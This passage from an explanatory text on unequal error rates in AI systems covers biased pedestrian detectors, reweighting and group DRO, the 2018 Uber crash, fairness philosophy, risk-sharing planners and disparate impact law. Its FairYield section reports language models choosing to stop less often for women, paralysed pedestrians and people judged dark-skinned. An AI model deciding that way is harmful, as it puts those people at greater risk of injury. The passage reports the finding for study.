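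In the researchers' early experiments, training a separate model for each group raised the error rates for both groups, because neither model could learn from the other group's examples. A detector trained only on children would have the same problem, since it could also learn much about heads, legs and walking from examples of adults.

### A training loss that favours the majority

Training adjusts the detector to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss counts every example equally, so a group with 3.5 times as many examples can have up to 3.5 times as much influence. Wilson and colleagues point out that people often blame this on "too little data", although the two problems are separate. A developer can change how much each example counts without collecting new images.

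They tested this by retraining Faster R-CNN with more weight on darker-skinned pedestrians. The table shows average precision under the strict overlap rule.

| Weight on darker-skinned people | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Tripling the weight helped both groups and left most of the gap. Both gains are larger than the variation between the ten training runs would explain, but that variation could explain the 1.2-point narrowing of the gap. The original gap may itself have been a sampling error.

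Lighter-skinned people gained too, which is odd because the change reduced their share of the total weight. This may be because giving some pedestrians extra weight also raises the weight of pedestrians as a whole, compared with cars and background. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could by giving the same extra weight to a random set of pedestrians. If that worked equally well, the original loss had undervalued people in general, not just darker-skinned people.

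### Training for the worst-served group

Wilson and colleagues chose their weights by hand. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets them automatically. It looks for the model that minimises

the highest average loss of any group.

During training, the program keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards the groups with the highest current loss. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains that this amounts to preparing for the worst possible mix of groups. For example, if the average loss is 0.6 for children and 0.2 for adults, the average on a street with equal numbers of each is 0.4. The worst case is a street with only children, where the average is 0.6.

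*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with much simpler methods on four standard datasets. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by treating a feminine face as evidence of blond hair. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group, averaged over the four datasets.

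| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% |
| Sampling small groups more often | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples until all groups are the same size | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead over the simpler methods came mostly from one dataset, and discarding examples was seven times faster. The benefit from discarding data is a reason not to collect images indiscriminately, because more pictures of the majority can strengthen a misleading shortcut.

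Choosing which trained model to keep mattered even more. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead of accuracy on the worst-served group, accuracy on that group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with a limited budget for age labels should therefore label the images used to choose between models before labelling the training set.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. The methods helped with some kinds of imbalance but not others, and better worst-group accuracy could come with worse precision, which for a car means more needless braking. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also found that group DRO was only a partial solution, and got better results from a variant that allows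 for uncertainty about the data within each group.

These were mostly tests of classification, and several of the datasets contain a shortcut like the one for blond hair. Children in street images are rare and small, but no obvious shortcut leads a detector to miss them, so the gains might be smaller. Also, while children have the higher loss, lowering the loss for adults doesn't improve Group DRO's objective. If noise keeps the children's loss high, training could make the detector worse for adults without making it better for children.

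### Noisy labels

The people who label training images may make more mistakes with one group. If they overlook distant children, the detector learns to treat small upright figures as background. To check, an investigator can have new annotators relabel a random sample of images, then compare the original labels' error rates for children and adults. The investigator can also review the detector's most confident false alarms, since some may be real children whom nobody labelled.

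Random mistakes partly cancel out in a large dataset, but consistent omissions, such as diseases missing from medical records, do not. The remedy is to correct the labels, including those in the test set. If the test labels stay wrong, the audit will count children the model newly identifies as false alarms.

The terms "noise" and "bias" can be confusing here. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) counts disagreement about the right label as noise, while *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* observes that researchers often call uneven label noise "label bias". Label noise, even when called bias, is different from the statistical bias that a more flexible model would reduce.

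### A missing category and the 2018 Uber crash

A system can also detect someone who fits none of the categories its designers planned for. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the system tracked her until the collision without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. This differs from the account in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, which attributed the crash to a low-confidence detection.

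The software repeatedly switched the pedestrian's label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path from the new label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

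The recorded speeds and distances suggest the car had time to stop. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. It could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the system's normal braking limits. But the software predicted that the bicycle would stay in the next lane, and detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

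Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car would only sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk management among the contributing factors.

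This gap did not follow demographic lines, but it put more risk on people who cross away from crosswalks, including those who live where there are few crosswalks. Someone in a wheelchair or pushing a loaded cart could face a similar problem. The sign of this problem is that the system detects a person steadily but keeps changing their label or predicted path. An investigator can test for it in simulation by moving the same pedestrian from a crosswalk to the middle of a block, or by adding a bicycle.

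Collecting examples of unusual cases helps, but designers will never think of them all, so the system also needs a safe response to objects it cannot classify. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when the label changed, so that it could predict a path across the road without identifying the object.

### The cost of each confusion

Sometimes the detector has enough information about a group but gives its members slightly lower scores. In that case, lowering the threshold a little finds many more of them and adds few false alarms. If false alarms rise steeply instead, the scores do not separate people from background well enough, and the developer has to change the sensor or the training.

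With more than two categories, the choice of threshold becomes a table of costs. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, studied networks that assign every pixel of a street image to a category. The network gives each category j a probability p(j). The developer supplies c(k, j), the cost of reporting k when the truth is j, and the system reports the k with the lowest expected cost,

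Σⱼ c(k, j) × p(j).

The default rule of picking the most probable category treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the network gives a patch a 40% probability of being road, 35% of being a pedestrian and 25% of being a cyclist. The default rule reports road, although there is a 60% chance that the patch is a person. If the penalty is 10 for mistaking a person for road, 1 for mistaking road for a person, and 0.1 for confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist, then reporting road has an expected penalty of 6, and reporting a pedestrian about 0.43. The default rule is worst for people who look partly like one category and partly like another, because the network splits their probability between the two.

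Chan and colleagues applied three sets of costs to one trained network: a default set, an "altruistic" set that prioritized people outside the car, and an "egoistic" set that prioritized the passenger's safety and comfort. The results are for the part of the image where the road usually is.

| Costs | Share of the area showing people that the system labelled "person" | Share of the area labelled "person" that showed people |
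|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Default | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

The network was identical each time, so the costs alone changed the missed area from 0.2% to 30%. The researchers chose these costs by hand to represent contrasting attitudes and did not propose them for real cars. With the altruistic set, more than half of what the system labelled "person" was something else, and a car that braked for all of it would be nearly unusable.

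### People the car recognises but does not stop for

If the car still treats groups of people differently when its planning software receives a perfect list of pedestrians, the cause is in the decision stage. FairYield, a benchmark that Yoldas and colleagues published in September 2026, tests this stage in general-purpose language models. Each scene states that a pedestrian is about to cross, so the model has nothing to detect, and a better camera or detector would not change its decisions. Qwen-3 chose to stop for 61% of women, compared with 92% of pedestrians whose gender the text did not give.

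The direction of the bias varied by model. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women (98%) than for men (97%), and less often when the text gave no gender. All four language models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed.

The researchers also tested models that work from photographs. They asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely, and kept the photographs for which it answered yes to both. They then asked whether the car should stop, and separately asked the model to guess the pedestrian's traits. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of people whose skin it judged white and for none whose skin it judged very dark. This evidence is weaker because the scenes differed in other ways too. We can also infer little from it about any usable car, since a model that almost never stops for anybody is unfit to drive.

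Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing demographic details before the model decides, but they did not test the effect. Filtering is needed because the model that wrote their scene descriptions mentioned gender in some of them without being asked. But a system that deletes such details can't give a blind person or a wheelchair user more time, as a careful driver would. A safer design might let these details make the car more cautious but never less.

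### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Too few examples, missing categories | Collection and labelling | Can make results worse for another group |
| Added sensors | Weak signals | Hardware on every car | May have the same blind spots as the camera |
| Slower driving near schools | Late detection, whatever its cause | Longer journeys | No help on other streets |
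| Abstaining | Cases the system knows are uncertain | Lost service | May withdraw service most from the group it protects |
| Human review | False alarms and false matches | Staff time | Reviewers may stop paying attention |
| Group-specific thresholds | Lower scores for one group | More false alarms | Requires knowing each person's group |
| Monitoring after release | Gaps that earlier tests missed | Labelled records of errors | Finds some gaps only after they have hurt people |

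Slower driving is the quickest remedy for a car, and it works even before anyone has found the cause. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 10 metres from 20 mph. The slower car can therefore detect a child at half the distance and still stop, and the child is easier to detect there because they look twice as tall in the image. A developer could lower the speed near schools until new data or sensors have measurably reduced the miss rate for children. The lower speed would not protect children on roads that the map does not mark as near a school.

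Abstaining means the system makes no decision. An X-ray program can pass an uncertain image to a radiologist, and a taxi company can keep its cars off the road in heavy rain. But a program abstains only when its output indicates uncertainty. If a detector gives a child a score close to zero, that score doesn't indicate uncertainty, so the program won't abstain. Even when abstaining works, it can burden groups unevenly. If a program refers 30% of one group's X-rays and 10% of another's, the first group avoids more mistakes but may wait longer for results.

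Human review has a similar limitation. An officer who checks every suggested face match can reject false ones, but a radiologist who sees only the X-rays that the software flagged cannot find the cases it missed. Reviewers also grow complacent when a system is nearly always right. The NTSB called the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of this complacency, and criticised the company for not guarding against it.

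Group-specific thresholds are easy to use where the system already knows the group, as a hospital usually knows a patient's age and sex. A separate threshold for children would not help a car detect them, because the car would have to recognise a child before applying it. The developer can instead lower the threshold for all small figures, or for everything near a playground, but the car will then brake needlessly more often in those cases. Where the groups are defined by race or sex, the developer needs legal advice, because using a protected trait in this way may be disparate treatment. Chen and colleagues add that adjusting a model's outputs after training makes sense only when the model itself can't be improved much. They consider it unethical to equalise error rates by randomly altering predictions about patients.

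Any of these changes can move the harm elsewhere. For example, extra training for one YOLO detector narrowed the gap between leg positions but widened the gap between side and back views. The developer should therefore repeat the full audit after each change and compare every group's error rate with its previous rate. Monitoring after release has to record near misses and late braking as well as crashes, because a remedy that works on test images may fail on streets those images don't cover.

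## When an unequal error rate is a wrong

A developer can make every repair it can think of and still have a car that protects adults better than children. Philosophers disagree about whether the children then have a moral complaint.

Suppose that in one city cars meet adult pedestrians 900 million times a year and children 100 million times. A company could replace the city's human drivers with any of three models of self-driving car. All the figures are invented.

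| | Serious injuries per 100 million encounters with adults | Serious injuries per 100 million encounters with children | Total serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Standard car | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Child-focused car | 3 | 5 | 32 |
| Degraded car | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The standard car lowers risk by 80% for adults and 50% for children. But an encounter with it is five times as dangerous for a child as for an adult, compared with twice as dangerous with human drivers. The child-focused car costs the same to develop, but its engineers spent more of the budget on detecting small figures and less on everything else. The degraded car is a standard car that the company has deliberately made worse at detecting adults.

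### Intention and foresight

The company that runs the standard car does not intend to hurt children. Philosophers who think this matters often appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm can be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not if it is a means to that good. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) retells the two cases that Philippa Foot used to explain the doctrine. A judge who has an innocent person executed to prevent a riot uses the death as a means. The driver in the trolley problem who steers towards the one person foresees a death but does not need it, because the plan would work just as well if that person jumped clear.

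The standard car passes this test, because the company gains nothing when its car hits a child. However, the usual versions of the doctrine also require the good to be important enough to justify the side effect, and whether it is depends on the alternative. Compared with human drivers, the standard car prevents 82 serious injuries a year. Compared with the child-focused car, it prevents nine injuries to adults and causes five more to children. That is at least a serious reason to choose it. The company's reason would be much weaker if it had kept the gap only to save a month of labelling images.

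All this assumes that the company knows about the gap. Before an audit, it neither intends nor foresees the extra injuries to children, so double effect does not apply and the complaint has to be negligence. That charge is weaker where nobody has published a warning. This is the case for wheelchair users, whom the pedestrian audits did not label, although a careful developer might treat the missing labels as a reason to investigate. After an audit, the company can no longer claim that the injuries were unforeseen, even if it did not intend them.

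### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot came to think that intention explained little in such cases. As Hölzer recounts, she put more weight on the difference between negative duties, which forbid harming people, and positive duties, which require helping them. Negative duties are usually stricter.

The stricter duty applies to the company because its own product does the damage when the car hits a child. The company might argue that it has only helped children less than adults, like the maker of a vaccine that works better in adults. But the vaccine maker did not create the disease, whereas the company put the car on the street. X-ray software that misses a tumour is more like the vaccine, since it fails to stop a disease that was already there. A police face search that returns the wrong woman is more like the car, because it puts her under a suspicion she would not otherwise have faced.

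A better reply for the company is that its cars replace drivers who would have injured twice as many children. This makes children safer as a group, but perhaps not each child, because the ten children whom the cars injure will not all be among the twenty whom human drivers would have injured. The same is true of nearly every safety measure, so this alone cannot condemn the standard car. But it does mean that the company is wrong to describe the children's safety as a favour.

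An audit of a car's miss rate changes the company's excuse for continuing to run the car, but not whether the company does harm or allows it. A car that hits a child does harm whether or not anybody has measured its miss rate.

### Three accounts of indirect discrimination

Philosophers and European lawyers use the term "indirect discrimination" for neutral practices that burden one group more than another. None of the three best-known accounts of why it can be wrong requires intent.

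Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. It is hard to decide what to compare their situation with. The standard car leaves children better off than human drivers do, but worse off than the child-focused car would. If human drivers were the only comparison, a company could give one group a tiny improvement and everyone else a large one without wronging anybody. The comparison should therefore include cars the company could reasonably have built instead, which gives the children at least some basis for a complaint.

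In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people in several ways. It can subordinate them by helping to keep their group in a lower social position. It can take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a trait such as skin colour as a disadvantage. It can also deny people a basic good they need to take part in society as equals. Subordination poorly describes what happens to children, since a detector that misses small figures neither reflects nor encourages contempt for them. The other two fit better. If parents keep a nine-year-old indoors because cars do not reliably stop for people of that height, the child loses some freedom and the use of the street. Still, the standard car would make that street safer than it is today, so the complaint is again about how much safer it could have been.

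In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Deborah Hellman argues that we have a reason not to act in ways that build on an earlier injustice and make its effects worse. In one of her examples, insurers turn away women whose partners beat them, because these women are more likely to need a payout. The insurers did not cause the violence and their figures may be correct, but they add to what the women have already suffered. Other reasons can outweigh this one. It has little force for most children, because their being short is not the result of an injustice. It has more force for children in a district that the city has left without parks or crossings, who may be in the road more often because of that neglect.

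If error rates differ by skin tone, the three accounts mostly agree that the difference is a wrong. The audits of pedestrian detectors do not establish a consistent difference, so the pulse oximeter is a better example. It misses dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. This is a harm on Lippert-Rasmussen's account. On Moreau's account, it makes good medical care harder to get for people whose social position is already worse. On Hellman's account, it adds to the effects of earlier injustice wherever that injustice helped make the patients ill.

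The accounts also cover groups that discrimination law usually ignores. Lippert-Rasmussen limits the word "discrimination" to socially salient groups, those whose membership affects how people treat each other in many settings. Pedestrians who stand with their legs together are not such a group. If a detector misses them more often, they can complain that the car is dangerous, but hardly that it discriminates. Homeless people who push their belongings along the road in a cart, by contrast, are a socially salient group with low status, and an earlier injustice may partly explain their situation. Their complaint would carry weight under all three accounts, whether or not a statute lists them.

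### Four ways to share the risk

These accounts identify what might be wrong with a gap, but a company choosing between cars also needs to know what distribution would be fair.

If the aim is the least total harm, the company should choose the standard car, with 28 injuries a year. The usual objection is that a total doesn't show who is injured. Hölzer warns that a fall in crashes can hide new inequalities of risk. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that carmakers should reduce harm but also share the remaining risk fairly. Berkey's main concern is cars that always prioritize their own occupants. Since the first buyers will probably be rich, such cars would shift risk to poorer people in ordinary cars. A detection gap can shift risk in a similar way without anyone programming it to, if a threshold that gives passengers a smooth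 ride leaves more children undetected.

A company that cared only about equal risk would choose the degraded car, because it is the only one that is equally dangerous for both groups. Few people would accept that choice. People who reach adulthood have faced both the higher risk and the lower one, which may make a gap between age groups less unequal, but children who are killed never reach the safer years.

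Giving priority to the worst off favors the child-focused car, but this principle has two versions. The strict one, maximin, is to make the risk to the highest-risk group as low as possible. Under maximin, the child-focused car is better however much the risk to adults rises, as long as it stays below the children's. The standard and degraded cars rank equally, since children face the same risk from both, so maximin needs a tie-breaking rule to avoid hurting adults without helping children. The milder version, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The child-focused car prevents five injuries to children and causes nine more to adults, so a prioritarian prefers it only if an injury to a child counts at least 1.8 times as much as an injury to an adult. The extra weight would be justified by the greater risk children face, not by their lives being worth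 more.

A minimum standard avoids this exchange rate by setting a maximum risk for every group. All three self-driving cars pass if the limit is 12 injuries per 100 million encounters, but only the child-focused car passes if it is 6. The company may choose any car that passes, and would presumably take the one with the fewest total injuries. The weakness is that the result depends on the limit, so somebody has to justify choosing 6 over 12.

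### Levelling down and status

The degraded car illustrates the levelling-down objection. If equality were all that mattered, replacing the standard car with the degraded one would be an improvement, although it would injure 72 more adults a year and help no child. Many philosophers conclude that a change that benefits nobody cannot be better. Others reply that this change is better in one respect, equality, but much worse overall. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they too can reject the degraded car.

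*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that engineers level down without noticing. It describes a program that underestimates the risk of lung cancer in Black patients. Its developers can first relabel some uncertain Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. When further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, they can close the rest of the gap by relabelling some uncertain white patients as low risk. This finds no more cancers in Black patients and misses more in white patients.

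Standard fairness methods tend to do both, because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing the least certain decisions in each group reduces accuracy the least, even when it makes one group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on data about income and credit. In both, the disadvantaged group's results improved and the advantaged group's got worse. The standard reports gave only the difference between the groups, so a user could not have seen either change.

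Their alternative is the minimum rate constraint, a version of the minimum standard. The developer requires, for example, that the program find at least 85% of cancers in every group, so making the better-served group worse off does not help meet the requirement. On the income data, this method raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the men's level and left the men's unchanged. It usually reduces overall accuracy more than the standard methods do. For a car, the lost accuracy would mostly mean needless braking, which is a small burden for passengers compared with a child's injury, unless it starts to cause rear-end crashes.

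The child-focused car injures more adults than the standard car, but it does not level down in this sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody, but accept losses needed to improve another group's position. An engineer with one budget for all pedestrians may have no way to protect children better without protecting adults slightly less.

The best reply to the levelling-down objection is that equality matters for people's status as well as their welfare. A group can be insulted by an arrangement that doesn't make it poorer or less healthy. Mittelstadt and colleagues take this reply seriously, but their examples show that equal treatment can itself be insulting. When a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. The closure applied equally to Black and white residents, but everyone understood that the city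 would rather have no pools than let them share.

Status is therefore no reason to choose the degraded car, but it is a reason against some ways of running the standard one. If nobody has noticed the gap, it doesn't reflect any attitude towards children. If the company publishes the figures, explains why it cannot yet close the gap and slows its cars near schools, families have little reason to feel slighted. They have more reason to if the company hides the figures to protect its sales.

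Making a service worse for everyone can also be a form of pressure. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A regulator could similarly suspend the standard car until it detects children better. But the city would go back to human drivers in the meantime, resulting in 82 more serious injuries a year, ten of them to children. Threatening to suspend the car might bring the same improvement without those injuries.

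### When the cause is physical

A company might accept all this and still say that the gap is nobody's fault, because small bodies are harder to see. On this view the gap is a misfortune, like a river sweeping away children more easily than adults.

Children's small size makes them harder to detect, but the miss rate also depends on the camera's resolution, the distance at which the car has to react, its speed and the streets it uses, all of which the company chooses. Two detectors, Cascade R-CNN and MGAN, processed the same images, and one missed far fewer children than the other. Similarly, physics prevents wheelchairs from climbing stairs, but an architect decided to put stairs at the entrance. The pulse oximeter's error also has a physical cause, but its makers decided how to correct for skin pigment and how many dark-skinned people to test.

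A physical cause affects what we can reasonably demand. If the only way to halve the children's risk were to keep every car below walking pace, the company could fairly refuse, and the remaining gap would be closer to a misfortune than a wrong. If an inexpensive camera upgrade would halve the risk, physics is a poor excuse. The company has to show which is true, and it can only do that by testing other sensors and speeds.

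### Planners with written principles

In 2020 a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed a way to share risk that combines several of these principles. Their minimum standard was that no category of road user should face more risk from self-driving cars than from comparable human drivers. Each new model and software update must meet this standard, so a good average across a fleet is not enough. The experts also recommended correcting existing inequalities. Researchers would identify the groups that suffer the most harm for the time they spend on the road, and carmakers could program cars to take more care around them. If cyclists were such a group, a car might slow down or leave them more room. The experts also mention young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired vision as possible cases.

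The standard car meets the first recommendation, because both groups are safer than with human drivers. The second favours the child-focused car, but the experts allow extra protection for one group only if it does not raise the harm to another above its current level. The child-focused car meets this condition if the current level is that of human drivers, 10 injuries per 100 million encounters with adults. If the city has already switched to the standard car, the current level is 2, and the child-focused car fails the condition. What is fair should not depend on which car arrived first, so it seems better to read "current level" as the level with human drivers.

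The other, more serious complication is that the experts also require evidence that a car can reliably detect the group it is supposed to protect. This condition makes sense for cyclists, because a car may detect them well and still pass too closely. But it excludes the groups that cars often fail to detect, and they need the remedy most. Cars could still take general precautions, such as driving more slowly near schools.

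Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned such principles into working software. Many times a second, their planner generates possible paths for the car. For each path it estimates every detected person's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its likely harm on a scale from 0 to 1. It discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless none stays below it. It then compares the rest partly by comfort and progress, and partly by an ethical cost:

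cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk between people + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × discount for responsibility.

The first three terms correspond to least total harm, equal risk and priority to the worst off. The third term doesn't account for how unlikely the worst harm may be, so the researchers added an exponent γ, which is at least 1, to reduce the term's size. The last term gives less weight to the risk to people who helped create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

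The researchers ran the ethical planner, with equal weights and without the responsibility term, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. With the ethical planner, the 100 highest risks in each category were clearly lower for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and similar for the car itself. But in the few simulated crashes, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same with both planners. This is modest evidence that written principles can shift risk, but it doesn't yet show that they prevent injuries.

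The planner also leaves out risks to people the car hasn't detected. Suppose that an adult and a child stand on opposite sides of the road, and that a collision would be equally harmful to either. A path close to the child gives the adult a risk of 1 in a million and the child a risk of 7 in a million. A path down the middle gives each of them a risk of 3 in a million. The planner takes the middle path because it has the lower average risk (3 against 4) and no inequality. If the detector misses the child, the planner compares only the adult's risks, 1 and 3, so it rates the path close to the child as the fairest and takes it.

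Two other features of the planner could also disadvantage children. The harm estimate leaves out age, in line with rules against weighing people by personal characteristics, so it cannot account for some people being more easily injured. The responsibility term would give less weight to the risk to a child who runs into the road, although we normally hold children less responsible than adults. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

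Later planners have the same limitation. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving program with a similar measure of risk, but gave it the true paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some random error added. No pedestrian in the tests went undetected because of size. The planner from Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) accepts slightly more risk for the car to protect others. It also estimates how predictable the car is to other road users, because a driver with the car in a blind spot, for example, is in more danger than it appears from the car's view. But the planner bases this estimate on what the car perceives. Tolksdorf and colleagues also found that a planner that considered only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put so much on the car itself.

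To compensate for a detection gap, a planner would have to allow for people the detector may have missed, which none of these three planners does. For example, if an audit shows that the detector often misses children beside parked cars, the planner could treat every spot beside a parked car near a school as if a child might be there.

### A written rule or an unexamined gap

One reason to write the rule down is that a car distributes risk with or without one. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that every choice of distance between two other road users shifts risk from one to the other. They would rather debate the principles openly than leave them to carmakers. Berkey adds that machine learning does not change the moral question, because the same values should guide both explicit programming and training. Outsiders can also test a written rule and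 object to it.

One objection is that the ethical cost looks more precise than it is. It multiplies a rough probability by a rough estimate of harm, then combines the result with weights that nobody has justified. Geisslinger and colleagues present their equal weights only as an example and leave the real ones to public agreement. Tolksdorf and colleagues report the criticism that the planner's principles can conflict, in which case the weights decide the outcome. A company could also advertise its planner as fair while its detector kept missing children.

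The survey by Chan and colleagues suggests that public agreement may be hard to reach, since passengers' answers differed from those of other road users. Krügel and Uhl found more agreement. They asked Germans to position a self-driving car between two other vehicles, where the middle of the lane made a crash least likely. On average, people moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer occupants, even when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car and so accepted more risk. But the result covers only the 1,807 of 4,104 respondents who answered two comprehension questions correctly, and the risk they accepted was hypothetical.

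Some decisions may not suit a formula. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a car that comes up behind a slower cyclist on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. The passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its current speed. The experts consistently put safety first, but thought the car could break the traffic rule in the right circumstances. The researchers also say that the European recommendations do not fully address routine driving. This criticism seems too harsh, since slowing down for cyclists is a routine part of driving.

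These objections are strongest against rules that assign a weight to each person in a scene, and weaker against a published limit on how often a car may fail to detect, or seriously injure, people in any group. Such a limit doesn't require weighing an adult's injury against a child's, and it covers people the car fails to detect. People would still disagree about where to set the limit, but an auditor could check whether a car meets it, and parents could see what risk to their children the company considered acceptable.

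## Testing a gap under disparate impact law

A moral objection to a capability gap does not give anyone a right to sue. In the US, the closest thing to a legal claim is disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine does not require intent, so it suits capability gaps. But it covers only some areas, mainly jobs, housing and credit, and the federal government has been trying to end it since April 2025.

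### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept its Black workers in the lowest-paid department. It already required a high school diploma for the better departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs well.

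In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a unanimous Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The company could not show that either requirement had much to do with job performance. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court added that workers could still defeat a job-related test by showing that another method would serve the employer equally well with less racial effect.

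*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate impact claims harder to prove. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the better-paid ones. The Court said that this imbalance alone did not establish disparate impact, and that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. Under the ruling, the employer then only had to offer evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of proving the business reason back to the employer but largely kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

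The 1991 Act sets out three steps. First, the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity. Two 2026 documents describe these steps in much the same way but disagree about how hard each step should be. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* is by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the doctrine's main critic in government, and *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* is by the National Women's Law Center, one of its defenders.

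A successful claimant can receive back pay and an order to change the practice. Title VII allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only in cases of intentional discrimination.

### The standing of the four-fifths rule

The Act does not say how large a disparity has to be. Federal agencies had provided a rule of thumb in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, using a figure that a California advisory panel had come up with a few years earlier. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

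The four-fifths rule helps agencies decide which employers to look at, and it has never been a definition of discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few people. Courts mostly ask whether chance could explain the gap. In a 1988 case, four justices described the rule as no more than a rule of thumb. An employer can still lose after passing it, or win at the second step after failing it. The rule has no legal force when an auditor applies it to a pedestrian detector.

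### A speech system that scores job interviews

Suppose an employer uses software to screen applicants for customer support jobs. Applicants answer recorded questions, a speech recogniser transcribes the answers, and a second program scores the transcripts from 0 to 100. Anyone who scores at least 60 meets a recruiter. The recogniser often mistranscribes speech in Indian accents, as Whisper-large-v3 did in tests by Ginjala and colleagues, so some good answers reach the scoring program as nonsense. All the figures in this example are invented.

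| Applicants | Number | Passed | Would pass with corrected transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian origin, Indian accent | 400 | 160 (40%) | 232 (58%) |
| Indian origin, American accent | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |

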